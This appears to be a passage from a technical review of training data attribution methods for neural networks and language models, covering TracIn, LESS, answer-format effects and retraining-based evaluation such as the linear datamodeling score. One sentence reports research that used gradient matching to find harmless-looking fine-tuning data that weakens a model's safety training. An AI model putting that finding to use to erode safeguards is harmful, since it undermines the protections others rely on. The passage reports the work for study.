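These tests provide good evidence against relying on the last layer in such classifiers, but less evidence about cancellation. Last-layer TracIn ranked one training comment among the 20 strongest proponents or opponents for 39 of 40 test comments. A shared direction could cause this, but so could gradient size. On average, 49 of the top 100 examples were also in the top 100 by the size of the loss term alone, while 22 were in the top 100 by similarity of last-layer features. The BERT experiments didn't include TracIn on all layers, so they can't show whether using word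 embeddings beats using the full gradient in BERT.

### Does cancellation predict bad scores?

Removing an example can change a weight that hardly moved in training. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and each of 100 examples has the loss ½(w − a)², where a can differ between examples. If a is 10 for every example, the gradients all point the same way, the weight moves to 10 and the cancellation ratio is low, but deleting one example leaves the best weight at 10. If a is 10 for half the examples and −10 for the rest, the gradients cancel exactly and the ratio is infinite, but deleting one example with a = 10 moves the best weight from 0 to about −0.1. When gradients cancel, a large gradient does overstate the effect of removal, but a ratio based on how far the weight moved is the wrong correction. Dividing by curvature, as influence functions do, gives the right order of magnitude in the second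 case.

Vitel and Chhabra (2025) make a related objection in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. Their theorem concerns a mislabelled example, a clean one, and two weights, the second with far more cancellation. It states that for some query, including the second weight increases the difference between the two examples' TracIn scores. For instance, suppose the mislabelled example has the gradient (−1, −5), the clean one (2, 5), and the query (1, 1). With only the first weight, the scores are −1 and 2, a difference of 3. With both weights, they are −6 and 7, a difference of 13.

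This shows that high-cancellation weights don't always make scores worse, but not how often they help. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that the difference can also shrink. Their measure is the absolute difference, so it doesn't depend on which example scores higher. With the query (1, −1), including the second weight changes the scores from −1 and 2 to 4 and −3. The difference grows from 3 to 7, but the mislabelled example now looks like the helpful one.

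Their measurements are more informative. They fine-tuned four language models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They calculated cancellation for three of the models at a single checkpoint, so these ratios aren't on the same scale as the earlier ones.

| Part of the network | RoBERTa-Large | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
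| Attention layers, by quarter | 8.5 to 10.5 | 4.0 to 8.4 | 15.6 to 17.7 |
| Classification head | 8.5 | 3.1 | 20.5 |

Word embeddings have the least cancellation, as Yeh and colleagues found. But the ratio for a whole layer can hide large differences between its weights, and some individual embedding weights had infinite ratios. In Llama, the classification head, which turns the network's final features into a label, had almost as little cancellation as the embeddings, yet its scores were among the least useful.

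To test how useful the scores were, Vitel and Chhabra took up to 4,500 training examples from each of eight language tasks and flipped 20% of the labels. They scored each training example against 500 validation examples, removed the lowest-scoring 30%, retrained and measured test accuracy. If cancellation made the scores worse, accuracy should have fallen as the ratio rose. For plain gradient products, the rank correlation between the ratio and accuracy was 0.0, 0.1 and 0.0 in the three models.

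This is strong evidence that the ratio is a poor guide to finding label errors in models of this kind. It is weaker evidence against the 2022 results, which concerned the prediction on one query at a time. The later experiments also froze the word embeddings, while the earlier ones mostly trained them. Yeh and colleagues had already noticed that freezing matters, because when they considered only training comments that shared few words with the query, no method found useful examples unless the embeddings stayed frozen.

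### Which layers did best

Vitel and Chhabra compared Grad-Dot, which they label TracIn, with Grad-Cos and DataInf. DataInf quickly approximates influence functions by inverting a small matrix for each training example and averaging the inverses, instead of inverting the average matrix. The table shows which part of each network most consistently gave the best accuracy when they averaged scores over validation examples. "Quarter" means a quarter of the attention layers.

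| Model | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos | DataInf |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | Word embeddings | Third quarter | Last quarter |
| Llama 3.2 1B | First and second quarters | First and second quarters | Second quarter |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Second quarter | Third quarter | First three quarters, nearly tied |
| Mistral 7B | First quarter | First quarter | Second quarter |

The best layers were mostly in the first half or middle of the three newer models, but RoBERTa-Large didn't fit this pattern. The best layer also depended on the method. When scores were averaged, no choice of layer in Llama clearly beat removing 30% of the examples at random.

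Averaging lets a few validation examples with large gradients dominate the total, so Vitel and Chhabra tried voting instead. At each layer, each validation example gives k votes to the training example with the lowest score, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero. They then remove the training examples with the most votes. The table shows Grad-Dot's accuracy on Mistral 7B, averaged over the eight tasks.

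| Part of Mistral 7B | Accuracy with averaging (%) | Accuracy with voting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| Layers 0–7 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Layers 8–15 | 73.3 | 78.2 |
| Layers 16–23 | 70.8 | 77.7 |
| Layers 24–31 | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Classification head | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| All layers | 70.2 | 78.3 |

Random removal gave 73.6%, and removing all the flipped labels plus some clean examples gave 81.9%. The choice of layer changed the result by up to five percentage points with averaging, and determined whether the method beat random removal, but it changed the result by only one point with voting. The late layers evidently contained useful information about wrong labels that averaging obscured.

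The voting method also ignores validation examples that the model gets wrong, which may explain some of the gain. Voting doesn't help every attribution method, since it made Grad-Cos worse on Mistral.

DataInf, which roughly corrects for shared directions, reached 73.6% with all layers and averaging, compared with 70.2% for Grad-Dot, which doesn't correct for them. With voting, both reached about 78%. Because DataInf's correction is only rough, a more accurate one might still help.

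### Choosing a layer in advance

The choice of layer changes the ranking. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa, 2024) measured this in GPT-2 by comparing, for 4,096 pairs of texts, the dot product of the full gradients with the dot product of the gradients from one part of the network. The correlation was 0.16 for word embeddings, 0.75 for layer 1, about 0.9 for layers 2 to 4, 0.78 for layer 5 and 0.38 for layer 6. Randomly projecting the full gradients down to about 8,000 numbers gave a correlation of 0.98.

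Schioppa concludes that people should avoid selecting layers, which is good advice for reproducing the full dot product with less memory. But if a shared component dominates the full gradient, a layer's scores can closely match those from the full gradient and still poorly predict the effect of removing training examples. Schioppa concedes that agreement with the full gradient may not be the definitive test.

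Nobody has established a rule for choosing the right layer before retraining. Vitel and Chhabra suggest checking what share of the flipped labels falls in the lowest-scoring 30%. With averaging, this share had a rank correlation of 0.4 to 0.7 with final accuracy, and with voting the correlation reached 0.9 for DataInf on Mistral. But calculating the share requires knowing which labels are wrong, so a developer would have to plant errors first. A layer that works well for finding planted errors may not be the best one for explaining a particular answer.

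Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, propose a way to choose a layer without planting errors. They write several versions of each validation example with the same content but different wording or formatting. For each layer, they measure the average gradient size after Adam's scaling and how much the gradient varies between versions. They put both on a common scale, subtract 0.7 times the variation from the size, and choose the layer with the highest result. This gave layers 12 to 16 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B, and layers 18 to 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

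They used the chosen layer to select 5% of a pool of instruction data, trained on that selection and averaged the results over five benchmarks. For LLaMA-2-7B, the average was 47.2%, compared with 46.4% for LESS, 46.2% for TracIn and 45.7% for random selection. For Qwen3-4B, it was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for LESS, 72.2% for TracIn and 72.4% for random selection. So a single middle layer at one checkpoint did at least as well as all layers at four checkpoints, but the gains were small.

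Only one experiment checked whether the rule finds the best layer. Gu and colleagues tested every third layer of LLaMA-2-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The rule's score peaked near layer 15, within the range of layers that gave the best models. The rule also doesn't guard against shared directions. In the two-weight example at the start of this section, rewording a text would leave the first weight's gradient at 10. If each weight were a layer, the rule would select the first, even though its gradient can't distinguish the related example from the unrelated one.

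## Answer format and other surface features

In a language model, answer format is a likely source of the shared gradient directions described above. Training on an example whose answer is a single letter pushes the model towards single-letter answers, whatever the question. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. They write that their gradient-tracing method for selecting instruction data "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds data that shows the reasoning a target task needs. If they are right, developers can use high-scoring examples to identify which data teach a skill. But if gradients mostly follow format, those examples may score highly only because their answers look like the target's answers.

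### How LESS selects data

LESS needs a large pool of instruction data and a few examples of the target task. The original experiments used a pool of about 270,000 examples from four public datasets, with none from the three target benchmarks, MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which the model answers with a letter. TyDiQA has questions in nine languages, with short answers taken from a given passage. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks whose sample answers work through the problem step by step, a format called chain of thought.

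The researchers first train the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool, using LoRA, and save a checkpoint after each of four epochs. At each checkpoint they compute the gradient of every example in the pool, convert it into the update that Adam would make, and project it down to 8,192 numbers. For the target, they average the gradients of the few examples in each subtask, such as one MMLU subject. The score of a training example z for a subtask s is

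LESS(z, s) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(Γ(wᵢ, z), ḡ(wᵢ, s)), summed over the checkpoints i = 1 to 4

Here Γ is the Adam update for z and ḡ is the subtask's average gradient. Each example's final score is its highest score over all subtasks, so matching one subtask is enough to score well. The training set is the highest-scoring 5% of the pool, which is 13,533 examples.

The table shows the benchmark scores of Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, after training on different selections. BM25 is a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query.

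| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 46.4 | 38.3 |
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| 5% chosen by BM25 | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| 5% chosen by similar hidden states | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| 5% chosen by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

LESS beat random selection by about three points on each benchmark. It also beat random selection on two stronger models, but both scored slightly lower on MMLU after training on the LESS selection than with no instruction tuning.

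Because these gains don't show why LESS works, Xia and colleagues looked at individual selections. Given a Bengali question from TyDiQA, BM25 and the hidden-state method picked Bengali examples from unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS picked an English example that asked for an answer from a passage. Language evidently influences the other two methods more. But the English example resembles the query in both its reasoning and the form of its answer, so it doesn't show which similarity the gradients reflect.

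The same ambiguity affects the selections as a whole. Xia and colleagues noticed that LESS took most of its data for BBH from a dataset of chain-of-thought answers, and they explained its main source for MMLU by noting that MMLU is mostly multiple choice.

### The same questions in seven formats

In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues varied task and format separately. They took questions from five benchmarks: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (reading comprehension), GSM8K (school maths), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting the output of code). They rewrote each benchmark in seven answer formats, which fall into three classes.

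| Format class | Answer formats |
|---|---|
| Judging a proposed answer | True/False, Yes/No |
| Choosing one of four options | A–D, a–d, W–Z, 1–4 |
| Structured output | JSON, a notation for data records |

This gave 35 datasets, and the researchers used 64 examples from each. They computed the gradient of the loss on the answer tokens, excluding the gradient for the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, so that two answers couldn't look alike just because they contained the same token.

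To compare datasets A and B, they averaged the cosine over all pairs with one example from each. Call this average c(A, B). Noise in the individual gradients lowers it, so two datasets that push the model in exactly the same direction can still have a low average cosine. Kim and colleagues therefore divided it by a measure of how consistent each dataset is:

corrected alignment(A, B) = c(A, B) / √(c(A, A) × c(B, B))

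Here c(A, A) is the average cosine between different examples within A. The formula assumes that each gradient in A, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a direction common to the dataset and independent noise:

gradient = √c(A, A) × μ_A + noise

The vector μ_A has length 1. The noise averages out when different examples are compared, so the expected cosine between an example from A and one from B is √(c(A, A) × c(B, B)) × cos(μ_A, μ_B). Dividing c(A, B) by the square root leaves the cosine between the two common directions. For example, if c(A, A) = 0.2, c(B, B) = 0.05 and c(A, B) = 0.04, the square root is 0.1 and the corrected alignment is 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.4.

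| What two datasets share | Corrected alignment |
|---|---|
| Format class but not benchmark | About 0.4 |
| Benchmark but not format class | About 0 |
| Neither | −0.001 on average, 0.03 at most |

Alignment was also high between different formats of the same class, such as options labelled A–D and 1–4, so the gradients reflect the structure of the answer as well as its symbols.

The result held for eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It also held at ten checkpoints of a Pythia model, at ten points in an OLMo model's pretraining (from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens), and after each stage of OLMo's post-training, so it is unlikely to depend on how, or for how long, a model was trained.

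This is strong evidence that the gradients of such examples share a component that varies with format. It is less clear how much this component affects a ranking, because LESS ranks examples by uncorrected cosines. In the numerical example, a corrected alignment of 0.4 came from an average cosine of only 0.04, which differences between individual examples could easily outweigh. The experiment also used plain gradients, while LESS uses LoRA gradients and converts the training gradients into Adam updates.

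Two questions from the same benchmark may also have little content in common. One TriviaQA question might be about a river and another about a composer, so learning one answer doesn't help with the other. The most closely related pairs would be two versions of the same question, but these make up at most 64 of the 4,096 pairs in each average. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about kinds of task, but much less about whether gradients can connect two examples that teach the same fact.

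### Formats in the LESS selections

Kim and colleagues also checked the selections that the LESS researchers released. They sorted examples by answer format using simple rules, which agreed with manual labels in 27 of 30 cases. For each target, they divided a format's share of the selection by its share of the pool. The last column of the table multiplies this ratio by the format's share of the pool to give its approximate share of the selection.

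| Target | Target's own format | Share of pool | Over-selection | Share of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Single letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | About 3% |
| BBH | Chain of thought | 3.2% | 2.4 times | About 8% |
| TyDiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | About 48% |

For every target, LESS over-selected the target's own format more than any other, and this pattern was stable across three random seeds. A method that keeps 5% of the pool can over-select a rare format by a factor of up to 20, but the preference was far from absolute. The MMLU selection included only about 450 of the pool's roughly 2,400 single-letter answers, although it had room for all of them.

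Most of the rest of the MMLU selection was short answers of other kinds. Long answers made up 68% of the pool but only about 14% of the selection. LESS therefore seems to have favoured short answers in general for MMLU, and letters even more than other short answers.

The BBH figure depends on how one defines chain of thought. Only 6% of the pool's chain-of-thought dataset matched the rules for that format. When the researchers counted the whole dataset as chain of thought, the over-selection fell from 2.4 to 1.7 times. Format and content are also hardest to separate here, because the step-by-step format contains the reasoning itself.

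### Format early in fine-tuning

An earlier experiment suggests that the influence of format depends on whether the model has already learned it. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) trained mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2020, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, always answering "True" or "False". They also shuffled the labels in a copy of the data, which could still teach the model to answer "True" or "False" but not when to give each answer.

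Before training, the cosine similarity between the gradients on the real and shuffled data was close to 1, so nearly all of the real gradient concerned the format. After 400 steps, the similarity was about 0.2. The model had already learned the format too well by step 300, when it answered "True" or "False" to 90% of TriviaQA questions.

This may help explain why LESS needs its brief initial training, which takes about 420 steps. When Xia and colleagues skipped it and used the gradients of the original Llama 2 7B, the average score on the three benchmarks was 46.2, hardly better than the 46.0 for random selection. With the initial training, it was 49.3. Perhaps the original model's gradients mostly reflected format, and those of later checkpoints reflected content more. But Xia and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and Kim and colleagues still found format alignment in models that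 had finished instruction tuning. A model trained on many formats still has to select the right one for each prompt, so the format part of the gradient may remain.

Format can also be a real cause of what a model learns. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used gradient matching to find harmless-looking data that weakens a model's safety training. Many of the selected examples were lists or maths, and rewriting ordinary answers as lists also weakened the safety training.

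### When matching the format helps

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the target's format often improves benchmark scores. They accept LESS's gains but dispute how the method is interpreted. Splitting the query's loss into two parts shows how LESS can produce these gains even if their criticism is correct.

Suppose the correct answer to a chemistry question is "B". Let f be the probability that the model answers with any of the four letters, and r the probability that the letter is right if it does. The probability of the correct answer is then p = f × r, so the loss is

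−log p = −log f − log r

If f = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the loss is 0.92 + 0.69 = 1.61. If training on history questions with lettered answers then raises f to 0.99 and leaves r unchanged, the loss falls to 0.01 + 0.69 = 0.70, although the model has learned no chemistry. A high score for the history questions would correctly reflect their effect on the loss, and perhaps the effect of removing them, but it would be wrong to take it as a sign that they teach chemistry.

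Many tests of accuracy compare only the probabilities of the four letters, so they ignore f. The model must still be able to match each letter to its option, and this ability can appear late. *OLMES* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model performed at chance on lettered MMLU questions until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while a version of the test without lettered answers could already measure some of its knowledge.

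*LLM Distillation for Efficient Few-Shot Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2024) compares matching a test's format with matching its content. A small model scored 37.9% on MMLU when trained on multiple-choice questions generated for ARC Easy, a school science test. It scored 39.3% when trained instead on questions generated for MMLU itself, so matching the content added only 1.4 percentage points. But some MMLU subjects are sciences, so the ARC questions may have taught some relevant content too.

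Retraining tests support LESS as a predictor of loss. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, ranked a pool of examples by LESS similarity to each of five target tasks, divided it into ten groups and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. Groups closer to the target tended to produce lower loss on the target examples. Similarity of hidden states or of sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate model that represent a text's meaning) predicted the loss poorly. *LESSER* (2026) found the same relationship for LESS. It also found a positive correlation in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task for a variant that uses only output-layer gradients.

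Test performance followed the scores less closely. When Nayak and colleagues compared the closest groups, sentence embeddings gave better test performance than LESS on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss on the target examples. This would make sense if LESS mainly lowered the format part of the loss. However, they didn't separate that part from the rest, and the loss also falls when a model matches the wording of the sample answers.

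LESS's advantage over random selection also shrank as the selected sets grew. When the researchers switched to a newer pool, Dolci Instruct, LESS still predicted the loss well, but the hidden-state and embedding methods matched or beat it on the tests.

Other comparisons with random selection are less relevant to format. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the LESS team, selected 10,000 examples from each of two much larger pools. The table gives average scores over several benchmarks.

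| Pool and model | LESS | Range of five random selections |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5, Qwen2 7B | 55.5 | 57.0 to 59.3 |
| OpenHermes 2.5, Llama 3 8B | 50.8 | 51.6 to 54.0 |
| WildChat, Qwen2 7B | 53.8 | 58.5 to 59.6 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 53.5 | 52.8 to 54.4 |

LESS did worse than every random selection in three of the four cases. But the researchers wanted a model that was good at many tasks, so they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as the target. LESS therefore selected for similarity to the pool itself, which its developers didn't design it to do. This is a good reason not to use LESS without a specific target, but it isn't evidence about format.

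Gradients may not be necessary for selecting good training data. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), random selection beat all but two of the methods tested, and the best method, RDS+, compares hidden states rather than gradients.

### A retraining experiment to separate the two

Kim and colleagues didn't retrain any models, so their results can't show whether gradient scores are wrong about removal. An experiment could test this by using lettered chemistry questions as queries and training on a pool that includes three groups of equal size:

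- chemistry questions with written-out answers
- history questions with lettered answers
- history questions with written-out answers, as a control

After scoring every example, the researchers would retrain the model without each group in turn, using several random seeds, and measure both parts of the query loss. Suppose the lettered history questions get the highest scores. If removing them raises the loss most, and mainly through f, the scores correctly predicted the effect of removal, and the only mistake was interpreting them as a measure of reasoning. If removing the chemistry questions raises the loss more, format is also a misleading guide to the effect of removal.

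The experiment should also vary how much of each group is missing, because a few hundred lettered answers may be enough to teach the format.

For data selection, the equivalent test is to train a model on each group alone and then test it on the chemistry questions in both formats. If training on the lettered history questions improves scores only when the answers must be letters, the model learned the format from them but no more chemistry.

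*How2Everything* (2026) used similar checks on models trained to write how-to instructions. In one, the researchers restricted the training data to particular topics, because a gain that came only from format should carry over to other topics. In another, they applied the same post-training to earlier pretraining checkpoints, because even a weaker model should be able to learn a format. They concluded that format alone didn't explain the gains. They didn't test gradient scores, but the same checks would work for data that LESS selects.

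To make selection less sensitive to format, Kim and colleagues suggest converting the whole pool to one answer format and testing whether selection then depends more on content. For multiple-choice queries, one could also trace only −log r, so that a training example gets no credit for teaching the model to answer with a letter.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, change the query differently, replacing its loss with the strength of a concept in the model's internal states, such as a direction associated with malicious answers. They argue that when the query is a single example, attribution favours training examples with similar wording and syntax, even with influence functions. They tested their method on four fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced the unwanted trait more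 than doing the same with ordinary influence functions, for about the same amount of computation. However, the researchers didn't vary format separately from content, so the improvement may not come from ignoring surface features.

Gradients could follow answer format in instruction data even if influence functions find more abstract relationships in pretraining data. Grosse and colleagues (2023) and Ruis and colleagues (2025) found influential pretraining documents that were related to a model's output in fairly abstract ways. Kim and colleagues point out that these studies concern how pretraining documents influence the text a model generates, not how similar the gradients of fine-tuning examples are. Most pretraining documents are continuous text with no separate question and answer, so there is often no answer format to match. The studies also used influence functions, which correct for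 directions that many gradients share, while the format experiment used plain cosines.

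## How retraining tests grade an attribution method

Retraining on altered data can test one suspicion, such as the one about answer format, or grade a whole attribution method. The most common grade is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK in 2023 to measure how well a method predicts the outputs of models trained on different data. They considered inspecting the top-ranked examples too subjective, and thought results on tasks such as finding wrong labels depended too much on the task's details.

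### The linear datamodeling score

Calculating the LDS takes five steps:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, often half of the data.
2. Train a new model on each subset R times with different random seeds, which control things like the initial weights and the order of the data. Average the R outputs on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples it contains. This sum is the method's prediction.
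4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by retrained output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for many queries and average the correlations.

Suppose four training examples have scores of 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3 for a query. The output is the log-odds of the correct answer, so a higher value means the model does better.

| Examples in the subset | Sum of scores | Retrained output | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
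|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4 | 4 |

If there are no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 Σd² / (M(M² − 1))

where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. Here the squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

With only four subsets, a random ranking would do at least this well one time in six. Real tests use far more subsets. Bae and colleagues used 100, with 5 to 100 seeds per subset depending on the task, and up to 2,000 queries. All queries and attribution methods can share the same retrained models, so comparing ten methods takes no more retraining than testing one. Even so, *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) points out that hundreds or thousands of retraining runs are too many for tuning a method's settings.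 Some low scores may therefore come partly from poor settings.

Because the LDS uses only ranks, it doesn't measure whether the predicted changes have the right size. Multiplying every attribution score by 1,000 would leave the LDS unchanged. So would adding a constant to every score, since all subsets contain the same number of examples.

A gradient direction that most examples share therefore lowers the LDS only when it contributes unequally to different examples' scores. In the earlier two-weight example, a related training example scored 101 and an unrelated one 99. The 100 points they have in common add the same amount to every subset's total, so they can't lower the LDS. But if gradient lengths vary by 3%, those 100 points vary by 3 from example to example, which is more than the 2-point difference between the related and unrelated examples.

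### Leave-one-out retraining

An older test correlates the attribution scores with the measured effects of removing single examples. It works for logistic regression, whose loss typically has a single minimum that training reaches from any starting point. For the benchmark in their software library *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained 5,000 logistic regression models on MNIST digits, each with a different one of 5,000 images left out, and did the same for a small neural network. All the attribution methods did better than chance for logistic regression, but none worked well for the network.

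As in the earlier experiment on the concrete dataset, training noise hides the effect of a single example. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, or the letter A from B. They measured each training example's leave-one-out effect with several sets of initial weights. Between two sets, the effects correlated at only 0.04 for digits and 0.01 for letters. An attribution method that exactly reproduced the effects from one set would have failed the same test with another.

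TracInCP's scores were much more stable, with correlations of 0.78 for digits and 0.79 for letters. But stability doesn't show that scores are accurate. Grad-Cos was even more stable, with correlations of about 0.96 for both, yet it was among the worst methods at finding planted examples. A score based on word overlap would be perfectly stable because it doesn't depend on the model.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of a single training example differs from zero. They trained each network ten times with and without the example, and used five checkpoints from the end of each run. The table shows the average p-value over all pairs of training and test images. If no training image had an effect, the average should be about 0.5.

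| Training set | Initial weights vary | Only the batches vary |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 photos | 0.692 | 0.487 |

These training sets were tiny, so each image made up at least 0.2% of the data. In the full CIFAR-10 training set, an image makes up 0.002%, so its effect is probably even harder to detect. Nguyen and colleagues found a few pairs with a clear effect, and they recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs.

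One remedy is to average over many seeds, but this takes more retraining. *MAGIC* fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so that only the choice of training data can change the output. This shows how one particular run would have gone with different data. MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the outputs of ResNet-9 models retrained without random 1% portions of CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. But K and Søgaard also kept the initial weights the same when they removed an example, and the effects they measured still didn't carry over to other initial weights. Developers who plan to train a new model therefore need an average over seeds.

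### Removing the top-ranked examples

In another test, researchers remove the examples that a method ranks as the strongest proponents of a query, retrain the model, and check whether its answer changes. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes a version called the brittleness test, in which researchers count how many examples they must remove to flip a prediction, and a lower count indicates a better method.

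Bae and colleagues chose 100 test examples that five models trained with different seeds all classified correctly. For each test example, they removed up to k of its top proponents, retrained with three seeds, and checked whether the new models misclassified it on average. They used six values of k, so each attribution method could require 100 × 6 × 3 = 1,800 retraining runs. Unlike the LDS runs, these can't be reused for other methods or test examples, because each method removes different training examples for each test example. As a baseline, they removed random training examples from the test example's class.

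This test is suited to finding the few examples that matter most, but it ignores the rest of the ranking, including all the opponents. The result also depends on how confident the model was to begin with. Removing a few moderately helpful examples may flip the answer for a query close to the boundary between two classes, while a confident prediction can stay the same even after its strongest proponents are removed.

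### How training noise lowers the score

Removing half of the data has a larger effect than removing one example, but randomness in retraining still lowers the LDS. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculated by how much. For a given query, let σ_F² be the variance of the expected output across subsets, and σ_ε² the variance between seeds on the same subset. Their ratio compares noise with signal:

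λ = σ_ε² / σ_F²

Averaging over R seeds leaves a noise variance of σ_ε²/R, so the total variance of the measured outputs is σ_F² + σ_ε²/R. The noise has no connection to the attribution scores, so it doesn't change the covariance between predictions and outputs. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives

measured correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

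This formula is for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. It is also a good approximation for rank correlations, which differed from ordinary ones by no more than about 0.02 in the 220 settings that Vary and colleagues checked. The table gives the factor by which noise multiplies the correlation at their median values of λ.

| Model and data | Median λ | Factor with one seed | Factor with five seeds |
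|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

In QNLI, a model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and WikiText-2 is a set of encyclopedia articles. The noise is probably larger for CIFAR-10 because the CIFAR-10 models start from random weights, while the two language models start from pretrained ones.

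With five seeds, an LDS of 0.30 therefore corresponds to a noise-free correlation of about 0.39 on CIFAR-10 but about 0.31 on QNLI.

Noise can't explain why one method scores higher than another on the same query, because λ depends only on the retrained outputs and so noise lowers both expected scores by the same factor. If two methods have noise-free correlations of 0.60 and 0.20, then at λ = 3.43 and five seeds their expected scores are about 0.46 and 0.15. The better method still scores three times as high, though the absolute gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.31. Averaging over queries can change the ratio somewhat if one method does best on noisier queries than the other, but there is no reason to expect this to produce a large gap.

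Vary and colleagues also show how to remove the effect of noise. They estimate σ_ε² from the differences between seeds on the same subset, then subtract its share from the variance of the outputs. This requires at least two seeds per subset. On CIFAR-10, the corrected score with two seeds was much less biased than an uncorrected score with 20 seeds.

They used the same idea to estimate the usual five-seed score from only two seeds per subset. The estimate was as accurate as the direct calculation and needed two to five times fewer retraining runs. To test these corrections, they trained 12,000 models for CIFAR-10 alone (300 subsets with 40 seeds each).

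### Too few subsets, too few attribution models

Using a small number of subsets also biases the score. If ρ is the true rank correlation, the average error from using M subsets is

bias = 3(τ − ρ) / (M + 1)

Here τ is Kendall's correlation, the share of subset pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ is usually closer to zero than ρ, so the bias usually pulls the LDS towards zero. For normally distributed data with ρ = 0.5, τ is about 0.35. The expected LDS is then about 0.41 with four subsets and more than 0.49 with 100. Averaging over more queries doesn't remove this bias, because it affects every query.

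Vary and colleagues correct for it by also calculating τ. On CIFAR-10, the corrected score from 32 subsets was as accurate as the ordinary score from 96.

Attribution scores have noise of their own, because they depend on which trained model supplies the gradients. Averaging the scores over E separately trained models reduces this noise. If c is the noise-to-signal ratio of the predictions from a single model's scores, the correlation is approximately

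correlation with E models = noise-free correlation / √(1 + c/E)

Unlike λ, c depends on the attribution method, so averaging can change the gaps between methods and even their order. With c = 1, a single model gives 71% of the noise-free correlation and ten models give 95%. With c = 0.1, a single model is enough to reach 95%. A fair comparison should therefore use the same number of models for each method, or show how each score changes as the number increases. Vary and colleagues forecast the scores of larger groups to within 0.01, usually from only two models.

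Averaging scores over separately trained models probably helps TracInCP less than some of its competitors. K and Søgaard found a correlation of 0.78 between TracInCP scores from two such models, so averaging could multiply the scores' correlation with retrained outputs by at most about 1/√0.78, a 13% increase. Influence functions had a correlation of 0.02 in the same experiment, so averaging could help them much more. The networks in that experiment were tiny, but Bae and colleagues also found that averaging over ten models particularly helped influence functions, TRAK and SOURCE.

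### When effects don't add up

The LDS tests sums of scores, so it assumes each example contributes a fixed amount whatever else is in the training set. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, give an example in which this assumption fails completely. Suppose a model needs two facts to answer a query. Data groups 1 and 2 both contain the first fact, and groups 3 and 4 both contain the second. The model succeeds only if its training data includes at least one group from each pair.

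By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so every subset of two groups gets a predicted output of 1/2. Four of the six such subsets actually succeed, and the other two (groups 1 and 2, and groups 3 and 4) fail. Because the predictions are all equal, they don't rank the subsets and the LDS is undefined, even though the Shapley values are exactly right.

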